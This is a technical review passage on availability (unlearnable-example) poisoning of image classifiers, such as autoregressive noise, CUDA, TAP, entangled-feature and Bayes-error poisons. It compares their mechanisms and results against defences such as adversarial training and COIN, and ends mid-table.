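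TAP and SEP were crafted on supervised surrogates and still harm SimCLR, so a poisoner doesn't need a contrastive loss. Wang and colleagues built on this with Augmented Unlearnable Examples (AUE), which modifies EM by crafting the noise under the strong crops and colour changes of contrastive learning instead of the usual mild ones. If a classifier gives every such view of a picture the right class scores, the features behind those scores can't differ much between views, so lowering the supervised loss tends to lower the contrastive loss too. They prove a version of this for a simplified network but acknowledge that the bound is loose.

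As the colour changes and crops grew stronger over four steps, the alignment gap rose from 0.14 to 0.27, the uniformity gap rose from 0.07 to 0.34, and SimCLR accuracy fell from 83.5% to 52.4%. Most of the effect came from removing colour. Greyscale alone brought accuracy down to 58.7%, while stronger crops alone left it at 88.7%. So the noise seems to need to survive the victim's own changes to the picture, and EM's usual noise may fail against SimCLR partly for that reason.

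Applying the same change to TAP gave a poison that limited every victim's accuracy on CIFAR-10 to between 9.2% (supervised training) and 43.3% (BYOL). With the best version of TUE, the most successful victim reached 60.1%. On Mini-ImageNet, which has larger images, contrastive victims reached 43.1% to 48.4% with TUE, not far below the 48.7% to 57.6% of clean training, and 14.5% to 20.4% with AUE. AUE took 2.7 hours to generate for CIFAR-10, compared with 8.5 hours for the MoCo version of TUE.

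Contrastive models are nonetheless harder to poison than supervised ones. With a budget of 2/255, AUE reduced supervised accuracy to 34.5% but left SimCLR at 84.8%. The poison must also cover more of the training data to work on contrastive models. When Ren and colleagues applied TUE to a single class of CIFAR-10, supervised accuracy on that class fell to 0.20% or less, while contrastive accuracy on it remained between 82.70% and 94.40%. A person who poisons only her own photographs would therefore get little protection from TUE against a scraper who uses contrastive learning.

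Poisoning can also damage different parts of the victim model. Wang and colleagues froze SimCLR encoders trained on poisoned images and trained the linear head on clean ones. Accuracy recovered considerably for TAP, SEP, AUE and the modified TAP, so those encoders had kept useful features that the poisoned head failed to use. Accuracy stayed about as low as before for TUE and the plain contrastive poison, which means those encoders had learned little of value.

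Wang and colleagues mapped their perturbations in two dimensions with t-SNE, a method designed to keep neighbours close together, but did not compute CSD for them. The classes overlapped more for AUE than for EM, and more for the modified TAP than for the original. In each pair, the noise that works against both kinds of training has less distinct classes in pixel space.

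## Shortcuts that are not linearly separable

The classes of autoregressive noise cannot be told apart by their spread or distance in pixel space. Perturbations within a class are hardly more alike than samples of random noise. Yet Sandoval-Segura, Singla and colleagues (2022), in *Autoregressive Perturbations for Data Poisoning*, used this noise to reduce ResNet-18's accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images from 93.62% to 11.75%. The noise encodes the label in a rule that relates neighbouring pixels, and a convolutional network can detect this rule anywhere in the image.

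### A shared rule behind different patterns

An autoregressive process computes each new value as a fixed combination of the p values before it:

x_t = β₁x_{t−1} + β₂x_{t−2} + … + βₚx_{t−p}.

All pictures in a class share the same coefficients β. The first values are random, so every picture gets different noise.

Suppose the noise is a single row of six pixels and p is 2. In class A, β₁ = 0 and β₂ = −1, so each value is the negative of the value two places before it. In class B, both coefficients are −1, so each value is the negative of the sum of the previous two. Once the poisoner draws the first two values, the rule determines the other four.

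| Class | Noise | Largest response, filter A | Largest response, filter B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3, 1, −3, −1, 3, 1 | 0 | 3 |
| A | −3, −1, 3, 1, −3, −1 | 0 | 3 |
| A | 1, −3, −1, 3, 1, −3 | 0 | 3 |
| A | −1, 3, 1, −3, −1, 3 | 0 | 3 |
| B | 3, 1, −4, 3, 1, −4 | 3 | 0 |
| B | −3, −1, 4, −3, −1, 4 | 4 | 0 |

The first two patterns are exact opposites, and the next two are at right angles to both. The first pattern is more similar to the first pattern of class B (cosine 0.46) than to any other pattern in its own class.

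A filter that detects a rule consists of the rule's coefficients in reverse order followed by −1, which gives (−1, 0, −1) for class A and (−1, −1, −1) for class B. The filter slides along the row, and its response at each position is the sum of the three values under it, each multiplied by the corresponding filter entry. Filter A subtracts each value from the combination that produced it, so its response is 0 everywhere in class A. At the start of the first pattern, for example, the response is −3 + 0 + 3 = 0. On the first pattern of class B, filter A gives 1, −4, 3 and 1. The table lists the largest response after negative responses are set to zero, as a ReLU does, and a zero in the table identifies the class.

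A linear classifier cannot do this, because replacing the noise δ with −δ changes the sign of every score. If class A has the highest score for δ, it has the lowest for −δ. Random starting values make δ and −δ equally likely, so the classifier can classify at most half of the noise correctly, apart from what it memorises. Adding a constant to each score helps only the class with the largest constant. With ten equally common classes, this raises the limit from 50% to 55%.

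### From a row to a picture

For images, Sandoval-Segura and colleagues use a 3 × 3 window and compute its last pixel from the other eight, with a separate set of eight coefficients for each class and colour channel. They fill the first two rows and columns of a 36 × 36 grid with random numbers, slide the window across the rest, and cut off the first four rows and columns. Then they scale the noise to a Euclidean length of 1, which changes a typical value by about 4.6/255 and some values by more than 8/255. When they shrank the noise to fit the usual 8/255 limit, ResNet-18's accuracy was 20.49%, so the attack is weaker under that limit.

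The real coefficients sum to 1, unlike those in the toy example, so each filter's entries sum to zero. The filter therefore gives no response to a flat area of the picture, such as a clear sky, and any response there comes from the noise. In textured areas, the picture also contributes to the response.

A small network with weights set by hand shows how simple the noise is. It has one filter per class, a ReLU, a layer that keeps each filter's largest response, and a final layer that subtracts this response from 1. The matching class scores 1 and the others score less. The network correctly classified 5,000 perturbations from each of ten processes. The test used only noise, so it doesn't prove that a victim model will learn the rule from poisoned images.

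The poisoner needs no surrogate model or images. Finding ten sufficiently different processes took about 11 hours on one processor, but the same ten worked on other datasets. They limited ResNet-18's accuracy to 6.77% on SVHN and 11.65% on STL-10, which has larger images.

Noise with one random pattern per class is a useful comparison because it has no intra-class spread and is trivially linearly separable. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues tested both kinds at length 1 on several networks, and also at half that length on ResNet-18.

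| Noise | ResNet-18 | ResNet-18, half length | VGG-19 | EfficientNet | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One random pattern per class | 18.45% | 93.76% | 81.98% | 86.89% | 74.47% |
| Autoregressive | 11.75% | 14.28% | 12.35% | 13.47% | 19.66% |

When the noise is scaled to half its length, the perfectly compact noise has no effect, while autoregressive noise works almost as well as at full length. The matching filter's response stays at zero under scaling, as the paper points out, but this can't fully explain the difference, because scaling doesn't change the separability of a fixed pattern either. Random crops may matter more, because they move a fixed pattern but leave the autoregressive rule intact.

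Adversarial training still works against the noise. Zhu and colleagues found that it restored accuracy to 92.45% when it allowed changes of only 2/255, slightly above the 91.95% for clean data.

### Testing the noise with logistic regression

Yu and colleagues found almost perfectly linearly separable noise in nearly every attack they examined, and linear separability became the leading explanation for unlearnable examples. In *What Can We Learn from Unlearnable Datasets?*, Sandoval-Segura, Singla and colleagues (2023) extended the test to eleven kinds of noise. They subtracted each clean image from its poisoned version, rescaled the differences and trained logistic regression, a standard linear classifier, to predict the class. They measured accuracy on the training data because they wanted to know whether a linear boundary exists for those points.

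The model fitted at least 99.93% of the noise from ten of the attacks but only 39.58% of the autoregressive noise. It fitted 53.88% of clean pictures, so autoregressive noise is less linearly separable than the pictures it protects.

Zhu and colleagues repeated the test in 2026. The table gives both sets of results, for the noise alone and for the poisoned pictures, along with the clean accuracy of the ResNet-18 victims from 2023.

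| Training data | Noise, 2023 | Pictures, 2023 | Noise, 2026 | Pictures, 2026 | ResNet-18, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | – | 53.94% | – | 47.99% | 94.37% |
| EM | 100% | 100% | 99.32% | 99.37% | 24.56% |
| RobustEM | 100% | 77.21% | 92.97% | 81.46% | 26.86% |
| NTGA | 100% | 31.48% | 99.94% | 95.02% | 40.78% |
| TAP | 100% | 62.40% | 86.53% | 56.96% | 7.96% |
| Autoregressive | 39.58% | 53.97% | 42.09% | 48.13% | 13.77% |

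The two papers report very similar figures for autoregressive noise, both below the 55% limit. Their figures for NTGA images differ sharply, perhaps because the papers used different versions of the noise.

Autoregressive poisoning is a counterexample to the claim that effective noise must be linearly separable. It also refutes the weaker claim that the poisoned images must be linearly separable, since a linear model fits them no better than clean images. TAP images are only slightly easier to fit than clean ones, yet TAP does the most damage in the table.

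The result doesn't show whether linear separability is sufficient. The half-length random patterns suggest that it isn't always, since the noise alone is perfectly separable but did no harm.

Sandoval-Segura and colleagues suggest that effective noise may be better described as "simple" than as linearly separable. They suspect that optimisers usually produce separable noise because it is easy to find, whereas autoregressive noise comes from a formula. This is plausible, but simplicity depends on the learner. The autoregressive rule is simple for a network with filters but hard for a linear model.

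They also tried to remove linear shortcuts. Their method, orthogonal projection, fits a linear model to the poisoned pictures and then deletes the directions it uses:

X_r = X − QQᵀX,

where the rows of the data have been written as columns of X, and the ten columns of Q are perpendicular directions that span the model's weights. ResNet-18 then reached 90.37% on pictures that had carried one random pattern per class and 87.99% on those with random patches, close to the 90.16% for clean pictures after the same treatment. With autoregressive noise, accuracy barely moved, from 13.77% to 13.03%. This fits the idea that the first two kinds of noise rely on a linear shortcut and autoregressive noise does not.

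However, Zhu and colleagues report 84.69% for the same defence against autoregressive noise. This is hard to reconcile with their own separability test, in which autoregressive images were barely more linearly separable than clean ones. Until someone resolves the conflict, the projection results are weaker evidence than the logistic regression, which both groups ran with similar results.

### Victims that do not learn the rule

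If the rule is easy only for some learners, the damage should depend on the victim's architecture. Zhu and colleagues trained several kinds of network on poisoned CIFAR-10, including LeNet-5, a small convolutional network from 1998. The last two networks are fully connected, so each unit in their first layer has a separate weight for every pixel instead of a filter that slides across the picture.

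| Victim | Clean data | EM | TAP | TUE | Autoregressive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 94.45% | 24.17% | 11.21% | 11.25% | 17.41% |
| Vision transformer | 90.92% | 27.35% | 24.21% | 35.54% | 24.16% |
| LeNet-5 | 80.68% | 26.30% | 31.38% | 28.37% | 73.33% |
| Three layers, fully connected | 62.12% | 28.54% | 61.03% | 56.55% | 62.02% |
| Two layers, fully connected | 56.15% | 32.50% | 55.78% | 48.75% | 56.75% |

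Autoregressive noise has no measurable effect on the fully connected networks. Such networks would have to learn the autoregressive rule separately at each position, while a convolutional network learns one filter and applies it everywhere.

LeNet-5 is harder to explain because it does have filters. The hand-set network classified the noise perfectly with a single layer of filters, so LeNet-5's shallowness alone doesn't seem to rule out the shortcut. Training may fail to find a shortcut that a network can represent, especially when the image's content also produces strong responses. LeNet-5 may also have too few filters, but these experiments do not separate these causes.

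Sandoval-Segura and colleagues were surprised that noise designed for convolution harmed a vision transformer. The noise may have this effect because the transformer cuts the picture into patches, here 4 × 4 pixels, and applies the same weights to each. A 3 × 3 rule fits inside a patch, so those weights can act as filters.

The other attacks also weaken on simpler victims, even when their noise is linearly separable. A linear model can fit every TUE picture, yet a three-layer network trained on them reached 56.55% accuracy, about six points lower than with clean training. A linear victim reached 32.09% when trained on EM pictures, compared with 39.13% on clean ones. This may be partly because the victims were trained with random crops and flips, which the separability test did not use.

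The amount of poisoned data also matters. When Zhu and colleagues added autoregressive noise to only the aeroplane class of CIFAR-10, accuracy on aeroplanes fell to 0.7%. When they added it to one class of CIFAR-100, accuracy on that class was 90%, compared with 88% after clean training. EM reduced it to 8%. They suggest that poisoning 1% of the training data may not be enough for some attacks to work. Judging by this experiment, EM would work better for someone who wanted to protect only her own photographs.

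### Should one measure compactness in the victim's features?

The noise in the toy example is very compact when the two filter responses are used as features, even though the classes look mixed in pixels. In pixels, the four patterns of class A average to zero, and so do the two patterns of class B, so there is no distance between the class means. In the filter features, all of class A lies at (0, 3) with no spread, while class B lies at (3, 0) and (4, 0) with a spread of 0.5. The means are about 4.6 apart, so the ratio of spread to distance, CSD, is about 0.11.

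The architecture results are another reason to measure compactness in features. A measure taken on δ alone gives one value per attack, so it cannot predict both that autoregressive noise severely degrades ResNet-18 and that it leaves a two-layer network unharmed.

Choosing the features is difficult. As with the Gaussian model, the victim's features are a poor choice because training on the poisoned data shapes them. Compact clusters in those features may result from learning the shortcut rather than explain why the model learned it.

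A fairer test would fix the features before the victim trains, for example by using untrained networks of the victim's type or a surrogate trained on other data. If compactness in those features predicted the damage across architectures, it would explain the damage. Zhu and colleagues find lower within-class covariance in trained features for all the attacks they measured, but this leaves the question of cause open.

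### Blurring each class with its own filter

Convolution-based poisons also encode the label in relations between pixels, but they alter the picture itself instead of adding independent noise. *CUDA* (Sadasivan, Soltanolkotabi and Feizi, 2023) gives each class a small random filter. One entry is 1, and the others are random numbers between 0 and a blur parameter (0.3 for CIFAR-10). The poisoner applies the filter to every picture in the class and divides the result by its largest value to keep the pixels in range.

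CUDA's images look slightly blurred, with the largest changes along edges. These changes can far exceed 8/255, so CUDA is not directly comparable with additive attacks. Under standard training, ResNet-18 reached 18.48% accuracy with CUDA, compared with 94.66% on clean data. Adversarial training raised this only to between 44.40% and 51.14%, presumably because it prepares a network for small changes. CUDA took 10.8 seconds to poison CIFAR-10, while RobustEM took 22.6 hours.

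Sadasivan and colleagues describe the changes as not linearly separable, based on a t-SNE map of three classes. This is weak evidence because, as Sandoval-Segura and colleagues warn, linearly separable data can look mixed in such a map. One would need to fit a linear classifier to tell whether the changes are linearly separable.

Their theory explains more clearly how blurring can create a shortcut. The clean data consist of two Gaussian classes with means μ and −μ and the same covariance, the identity matrix I. Blurring multiplies each example by a matrix A_y, which has ones on its diagonal and a number a_y on either side of it, so each value gains a share a_y of its two neighbours. A blurred class has mean yA_yμ and covariance A_y², where y is 1 or −1. The best classifier for the blurred data has the boundary

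xᵀ(A₋₁⁻² − A₁⁻²)x + bᵀx + c = 0.

In the earlier two-class model, the squared terms cancelled because both classes had the same covariance. Here they remain unless the two blurs are equal. The classifier can therefore use how the values of x vary together, which can cause errors on clean data, where both classes vary in the same way. The theorem proves that, under some assumptions, at least one pair of blurs lowers clean accuracy, but not that every pair lowers it much.

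Autoregressive noise also fits this description. Its classes differ only in how neighbouring pixels vary together, so the earlier model could not account for it.

### Spread and distance for filters

Li, Wang and colleagues, in *Detecting and Corrupting Convolution-based Unlearnable Examples*, apply the ideas of spread and distance to the matrices instead of the pixels. (They are not the group behind BAIT.) In their model, a poisoned example is A·x, and the examples of a class may each have a different matrix A. They define two measures:

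- Inconsistency within classes is the variance of each matrix entry around its class average, averaged over all entries and classes.
- Consistency between classes is the cosine similarity between the average matrices of two classes, after flattening each into a list.

CUDA uses one filter per class, so its inconsistency is zero. Li and colleagues predict that raising either measure will restore clean accuracy, because the filter is then less predictive of the label.

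They first kept inconsistency at zero, fixed one class's blur at a = 0.6 and varied the other's from 0.3 to 0.9. Accuracy ranged from roughly 60% to 95%, rising as the two blurs became more alike and falling as they moved apart again. This supports the prediction about consistency, but the consistency measure is rather insensitive. Both matrices have ones on the diagonal, so even blurs of 0.3 and 0.6 have a cosine of about 0.955.

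The second test varied inconsistency while keeping consistency at 1. Accuracy rose with inconsistency, but only by about one percentage point, and it was always above 97%. Both classes drew on the same blurs, so there was no class difference for the victim to exploit. A useful test would have kept the class averages apart and varied the spread around them.

### Scrambling the blur

Li and colleagues multiply each poisoned example by a random matrix to raise both measures at once. The matrix replaces every value with a weighted average of two adjacent values at a randomly shifted position, with the shift drawn uniformly between −α and α. The random shifts make the combined matrices differ within a class, which raises inconsistency. On average, they also smooth both classes in the same way, which makes the class averages more alike and so raises consistency. For blurs of 0.3 and 0.6 and α =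 0.5, a direct calculation for long rows shows consistency rising from about 0.955 to 0.981.

Li and colleagues' defence for images, COIN, replaces each pixel with a weighted average of four neighbouring pixels at a random offset of up to two pixels in each direction. They also built two further poisons, VUDA and HUDA, which use vertical and horizontal blurs respectively. The table gives accuracy averaged over four architectures.

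| Poison and dataset | No defence | JPEG | Adversarial training | COIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA, CIFAR-10 | 24.92% | 41.65% | 47.04% | 72.41% |
| CUDA, CIFAR-100 | 13.42% | 30.18% | 33.85% | 47.41% |
| CUDA, 100-class ImageNet | 22.60% | 30.18% | 36.60% | 37.48% |
| VUDA, CIFAR-10 | 41.30% | 45.15% | 41.32% | 72.44% |
| HUDA, CIFAR-10 | 40.53% | 45.47% | 45.07% | 73.05% |

This is better evidence than a correlation across attacks, because Li and colleagues changed the poisoned data in a way that should raise accuracy if their hypothesis is right, and accuracy rose. Each result comes from a single run, but the gains on CIFAR-10 are far too large to be chance. They make it likely that the victim classifiers had relied on a consistent filter for each class.

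The experiment is weaker evidence about the two measures, because COIN raises both together and so can't show which one matters. COIN also scrambles fine texture unrelated to the class filters. It works against some additive poisons as well. For example, it raised accuracy on data with the one-pixel shortcut from 28.4% to 80.1%, although that attack uses no filters, so COIN must disrupt shortcuts in more than one way.

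The results also lack a baseline for clean pictures scrambled the same way, so we can't tell how much of the remaining gap comes from surviving poison and how much from damage to the pictures. The gap is largest on ImageNet, where COIN is barely better than adversarial training. A more specific intervention would leave the pictures' texture unchanged and draw each picture's blur from a distribution for its class. It would then vary the width of those distributions and the distance between them separately.

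## Poisons that push features toward other classes

Most of the shortcuts so far are patterns that clean pictures lack, such as coloured patches or a rule linking neighbouring pixels. Targeted adversarial poisoning (TAP) instead uses features that clean pictures contain, but attaches them to the wrong class. The poisoner changes a picture of a dog until a network classifies it as a cat, and keeps the label "dog". Other attacks try to make the classes overlap in an encoder's feature space. These poisons can do harm too, although the Classwise Separability Discriminant (CSD) gives a high score for the opposite properties, a small spread within each class and a large distance between classes.

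### How TAP moves a picture into another class

With the surrogate's weights fixed at θ*, Fowl and colleagues solve

minimise over δ the sum of L(f(xᵢ + δᵢ; θ*), π(yᵢ)), with every δᵢ inside the budget.

Here π assigns each class a wrong class as its target, and no two classes share a target. For example, the poisoner might push all dog images toward "cat" and all cat images toward "ship". The poisoner takes 250 small gradient steps. The untargeted version omits π and raises the loss for the correct label.

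A small change to a picture can move its features a long way because the effects of changing thousands of pixel values can add up. Suppose one unit of the encoder computes a weighted sum of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 picture, and every weight is +0.01 or −0.01. The poisoner raises each value that has a positive weight by 8/255 and lowers the others by 8/255. The sum then changes by 3,072 × 0.01 × 8/255, or about 0.96. Random noise of the same size typically changes the sum by only √3,072 × 0.01 × 8/255, or about 0.017, because its effects mostly cancel out. Later layers can add up such changes in the same way, until the features land in the region that the head assigns to cats.

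The classes can therefore swap positions in the surrogate's feature space and still be well separated. If poisoned dog images lie where clean cat images were, a victim model can easily learn to label cat features as "dog".

### Do the pictures carry usable features of the wrong class?

Fowl and colleagues first checked that the victim networks had trained properly. ResNet-18 fitted 99.99% of the poisoned images but classified only 6.16% of their clean originals correctly. It had learned features that predicted the labels of the poisoned images but misled it on the clean ones.

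A victim that has learned to associate cat features with the label "dog" should classify clean images of cats as dogs. Fowl and colleagues compared the victim's errors on clean test images with the class changes the attack had produced in the surrogate. The two networks confused the same pairs of classes, even though the victim was trained from scratch.

The researchers then relabeled each poisoned picture with the surrogate's prediction, so a dog with cat features was labeled "cat". ResNet-18's accuracy on clean pictures rose from 6.25% to 75.69%. The new labels look wrong to a person, so the network must have learned about real cats from the perturbations.

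This result could also come from the labels alone, because a surrogate's labels carry some information about its decision boundaries whatever the pictures show. Fowl and colleagues tested this by having the CIFAR-10 surrogate label house-number photographs and training a network on them. That network did not reach comparable accuracy on CIFAR-10, so the labels alone are an unlikely explanation. Still, the original result of 75.69% is about nineteen points below clean training, a larger gap than their phrase "almost as well" suggests.

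If the poison were instead a compact pattern unrelated to any class, relabelling would only change the label attached to the pattern, and the victim would still learn nothing about cats. Clean pictures also lack the pattern, so the shortcut doesn't help classify them and accuracy tends towards chance. With TAP, a clean picture of a cat contains the feature that the victim has learned to label "dog". This can push accuracy below chance, which the two-class Gaussian model could not explain.

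However, a victim that relied entirely on the misplaced features would have close to zero accuracy, and reported accuracies are higher. *Dual-branch Robust Unlearnable Examples* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports 31.41% for TAP, with a standard deviation of 5.41 points over three runs. The matching confusions and the relabelling test are therefore better evidence for the mechanism than the final accuracy.

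TAP still needs the classes to be distinguishable. On the full ImageNet dataset, with 1,000 classes and a budget of 8/255, the targeted version cut accuracy from 66.56% to 1.45%, while the untargeted version left it at 36.63%. Fowl and colleagues suggest that the untargeted attack moves pictures into relatively few classes. If dogs, wolves and foxes all acquire sheep features, the victim cannot use those features to choose among the three labels and may ignore them. On CIFAR-10, the targeted version also reduced accuracy more at 4/255 (to 23.79%, against 40.14% for the untargeted version), though the untargeted version was slightly stronger at 8/255.

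### What adversarial training removes

Fowl and colleagues tested several defences against class-targeted TAP. Accuracy reached only 11.94% with blurred images and 6.55% with random noise of the same size as the poison, but 83.01% with adversarial training. Random noise barely moves a feature that depends on thousands of coordinated pixel changes, whereas adversarial training searches for those changes.

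Tao, Feng and colleagues (2021), in *Better Safe Than Sorry*, explain the recovery with an upper bound. Suppose the poisoner changes each pixel value by at most ε, and the victim trains against any further change η of at most ε. Then for every picture

L(f(x), y) ≤ max over η of L(f(x + δ + η), y),

because η = −δ is one of the allowed changes, and it restores the clean picture. The right-hand side is the loss that adversarial training minimises on the poisoned data. If the victim gets it close to zero, the loss on the clean originals must be close to zero too.

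Adversarial training weakens TAP because TAP works by reversing non-robust features, which help to predict the class but which a small perturbation can reverse. Adversarial training with the same budget as the poisoner can reverse them again at every step, so they no longer predict the label reliably. The victim then has to use features that survive, such as an animal's overall shape, which the poisoner's small budget leaves mostly intact.

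Adversarial training can recover accuracy lost to poisoning, but it can also lower a model's accuracy. Fowl and colleagues cite a ResNet-50 whose ImageNet accuracy fell from 76.13% to 47.91% when it was adversarially trained on clean data.

### Entangled features

The bound guarantees a low clean loss only if the victim can reach a low adversarial loss on the poisoned data, so a poison that prevents this could still do harm.

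In *Is Adversarial Training Really a Silver Bullet for Mitigating Data Poisoning?*, Wen, Zhao and colleagues (2023) tried to poison adversarially trained classifiers by giving images from different classes shared, or "entangled", features. Researchers had largely agreed that poisons could hardly harm such classifiers when the defence budget was at least as large as the poison's.

Their published code first trains a reference model and computes the centre μ of each class, then generates the perturbations. As *A Survey on Unlearnable Data* (2025) describes them, the centres are average outputs of the network's penultimate layer, and the attack has two versions. With g as that encoder, the objectives are

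push: maximise over δ the distance from g(x + δ) to μ_y, the centre of the picture's own class;
pull: minimise over δ the distance from g(x + δ) to μ_k, the centre of the nearest other class.

Pushing raises a class's intra-class spread, and pulling lowers the inter-class distance. Pulling resembles TAP, but the features that a picture acquires don't reliably identify its label, because several classes can share the same nearest neighbour and pictures of one class can have different nearest neighbours.

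The one-feature example from the Gaussian model shows that a poison's effect depends heavily on how far it moves the features. Classes A and B have means at +1 and −1, with a standard deviation of 1. The poisoner shifts each class as a whole, and the victim then finds the best classifier for the poisoned data.

| Poisoned means of A and B | Lowest possible error on poisoned data | Accuracy on clean data |
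|---|---|---|
| +1 and −1 (no shift) | 15.9% | 84.1% |
| +0.5 and −0.5 | 30.9% | 84.1% |
| 0 and 0 | 50% | 50% (guessing) |
| −1 and +1 | 15.9% | 15.9% |

The last row is analogous to TAP. The poisoned classes are as easy to separate as the clean ones, but the rule that separates them is reversed. In the second row, the classes overlap much more than before, but the best boundary is still at zero, so a victim with unlimited data loses no accuracy.

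Partial overlap between classes is harmful when training data is limited. A real encoder has many features, and the victim model must learn from a finite sample which of them distinguish the classes. Smaller gaps between classes are harder to tell from chance differences, so the model needs more images to learn the same rule. A result from Wen and colleagues is consistent with this. With perturbations limited to 8/255 for both the poison and the defence, their attack lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 13.31 points, as much as discarding 83% of the training data.

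Zhu and colleagues tested TAP and entangled features against adversarial training with several budgets. The table gives ResNet-18's accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 pictures.

| Change allowed by the defence | Clean training data | TAP | Entangled features |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (standard training) | 94.45% | 11.21% | 91.96% |
| 2/255 | 91.95% | 22.48% | 81.38% |
| 4/255 | 89.77% | 88.14% | 77.95% |
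| 6/255 | 87.54% | 85.48% | 76.84% |
| 8/255 | 85.10% | 82.70% | 75.72% |

TAP's effectiveness drops sharply as the defence's budget rises from 2/255 to 4/255, well below the poison's budget of 8/255. The bound's guarantee requires the two budgets to match, but in practice the victim recovers as soon as the misplaced features become too unreliable to use.

Entangled features barely affect standard training. A standard victim can also use non-robust features, which may still separate the classes when the robust ones overlap. Under adversarial training at 8/255, entangled features lower accuracy by 9.4 points, compared with 2.4 for TAP. The defence removes the non-robust features and leaves the victim with robust ones that the poison has made less distinct. Allowing further changes to the poisoned images makes the classes harder to separate, because each image must keep its label throughout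 a neighbourhood, and the neighbourhoods of different classes conflict.

Zhu and colleagues describe the attack as ineffective against small defence budgets, but their figures contradict this. At a budget of 2/255, it lowers accuracy by 10.6 points compared with clean data, slightly more than the 9.4 points at 8/255. It is much weaker than TAP at 2/255, which may be what they meant. The drop at 8/255 is also smaller than the 13.31 points that Wen and colleagues report, so the strength of the attack is somewhat uncertain.

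If this account is right, a poison for adversarially trained victims has to alter robust features. *Fooling Adversarial Training with Inducing Noise* (2021) supports this. Its poisons cut the victim's final robust accuracy from about 50% to about 30% when crafted on an adversarially trained surrogate, but were ineffective when crafted on a standard one. Robust accuracy is accuracy on test pictures under attack, so these numbers are not comparable with those in the table.

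### Maximising the Bayes error

The Bayes error is the error rate of the best possible classifier for a given distribution of data. It is zero if a picture always determines its class, and it grows as classes overlap more. Zhang, Sun and colleagues try to raise the Bayes error directly in *Towards Provably Unlearnable Examples via Bayes Error Optimization* (2025).

They estimate it from each picture's neighbours. For picture i, the estimated probability of class c is

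p(c | xᵢ) = (sum of s(xⱼ, xᵢ) over other pictures j in class c) / (sum of s(xⱼ, xᵢ) over all other pictures j),

where the similarity s falls with distance, for example as a bell curve. The estimated Bayes error is the average of 1 − max_c p(c | xᵢ). For colour pictures, Zhang and colleagues measure the distances in the feature space of a ResNet-18. They then follow the gradient of the estimate with respect to the pixels and clip each perturbation to 8/255.

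Suppose that 75% of the similarity around a picture comes from dogs and 25% from cats. The picture then contributes 0.25 to the estimate. Its contribution rises to 0.5 if it moves to where the shares are equal, and falls back to 0.25 if it keeps moving until the cats' share reaches 75%. This objective therefore rewards moving pictures to the border between classes, whereas TAP rewards moving them across it.

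On CIFAR-10, the estimated error rose from 0.0565 to 0.2453, and the classes overlapped much more in a t-SNE map of the features. A ResNet-18 trained only on poisoned images reached 28.12% accuracy on clean ones. Across four other architectures, accuracy ranged from 18.14% for VGG-19 to 30.54% for MobileNet-V2. Many shortcut attacks reduce accuracy further when they poison the whole training set.

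The unusual result concerns mixed data, where half of the pictures are clean and half poisoned.

| Experiment | Clean half alone | With the poisoned half added |
|---|---|---|
| TAP, Fowl and colleagues | 92.48% | 92.20% |
| Error-minimising noise, Zhang and colleagues | 91.16% | 92.51% |
| Bayes-error poison, Zhang and colleagues | 91.16% | 69.68% |

Adding TAP pictures to clean ones doesn't improve a scraper's classifier and barely harms it. Adding the Bayes-error pictures lowers accuracy by more than 21 points, so the scraper would do better to discard them. Zhang and colleagues report that their poison lowered accuracy in every mixture they tried. Averaged over the mixtures, victims' accuracy was about 8 points lower than with error-minimising noise and 9 points lower than with the attack by Wen and colleagues.

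The theory behind the method doesn't explain this result. Zhang and colleagues argue that a higher Bayes error lowers the best performance any model can reach, but that bound applies to test data drawn from the poisoned distribution, and the victim's model is tested on clean images. The table of shifted means includes two counterexamples. Moving the means to ±0.5 nearly doubles the error on poisoned data without lowering clean accuracy, and swapping them ruins clean accuracy without changing the error on poisoned data.

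The estimated 0.2453 is also unlikely to be a true Bayes error. People can still recognise the pictures after a change of 8/255, and the best possible classifier can't do worse than a person. What rose is the overlap in one particular encoder, and a victim with a different encoder might be able to separate the same pictures. Zhang and colleagues do prove that their estimate converges to the true value as the number of pictures n grows, with an error of at most a constant times

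σ² + 1/√(nσᵈ),

up to different constants on the two terms, where σ is the width of the bell curve and d the number of features. Halving σ requires 2ᵈ times as many pictures to keep the second term fixed. ResNet-18 normally produces 512 features, so the theorem offers no practical assurance for CIFAR-10. A further theorem guarantees that small enough gradient steps don't lower the estimate, which is a statement about the optimiser and not about the victim's accuracy.

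The poisoned pictures more likely do damage because they act like mislabelled ones. A dog picture that has moved towards the cats in feature space but is still labelled "dog" contradicts the clean cat pictures nearby, and a network that fits both may learn an erratic boundary. Yet TAP pictures also carry features of the wrong class and do almost no harm in the same mixture. Perhaps TAP's changes are so consistent that the network can learn them as a separate rule, while pictures scattered along the borders interfere with the clean ones. Nobody has tested this. A first experiment could train networks on half-clean mixtures, using the same kind of perturbation to push pictures towards either a single target for each class or a random one.

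Adversarial training raised accuracy on the fully poisoned data from 28.12% to 74.5%. Zhang and colleagues put the remaining loss at 21.5%, but they seem to be comparing this result with standard training on clean images. Zhu and colleagues measured 85.10% for adversarial training on clean data. Against that baseline, the poison would account for a loss of only about 11 points, close to the effect of entangled features.

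### When separation harms and when overlap does

Standard training is most vulnerable when a misleading rule easily separates the classes. The rule may use a foreign pattern or, as in TAP, real features with the wrong label. Making the classes overlap removes information but does not by itself give the victim a wrong rule to learn. *Toward Availability Attacks in 3D Point Clouds* (2024) tried to combine the two on three-dimensional shapes, with an adversarial poison that also scattered the features within each class and brought different classes closer. This poison did worse than an error-minimising counterpart, but the paper suggests that the extra term may have needed longer optimisation, so the result is weak evidence against overlap.

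The Bayes-error poison and entangled features are both supposed to create overlap, but the former reduces standard accuracy to 28.12% while the latter leaves it at 91.96%. The difference may lie in which features they change. If Zhang and colleagues used an ordinary ResNet-18 as their encoder, their perturbations may mostly alter non-robust features and add adversarial features of neighbouring classes, much as TAP does. The relabelling test could check this. If the images became useful for training once they carried the surrogate's labels, misplaced features would be a better explanation than overlap.

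Under adversarial training, overlap in robust features is harmful because the defence has no better features to use. But separation can also survive if the shortcut is too large or too robust for the defence to reverse. Wang, Zhang and colleagues tested this with DUNE, which combines two perturbations that push pictures towards the same wrong class. One is a pixel perturbation within 8/255, as in TAP. The other shifts the brightness of the red, green and blue channels by fixed amounts for each class. Measures of visual similarity limit this colour shift instead of the usual pixel budget.

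| Perturbation, ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 | Standard training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Pixels only | 28.59% | 78.91% |
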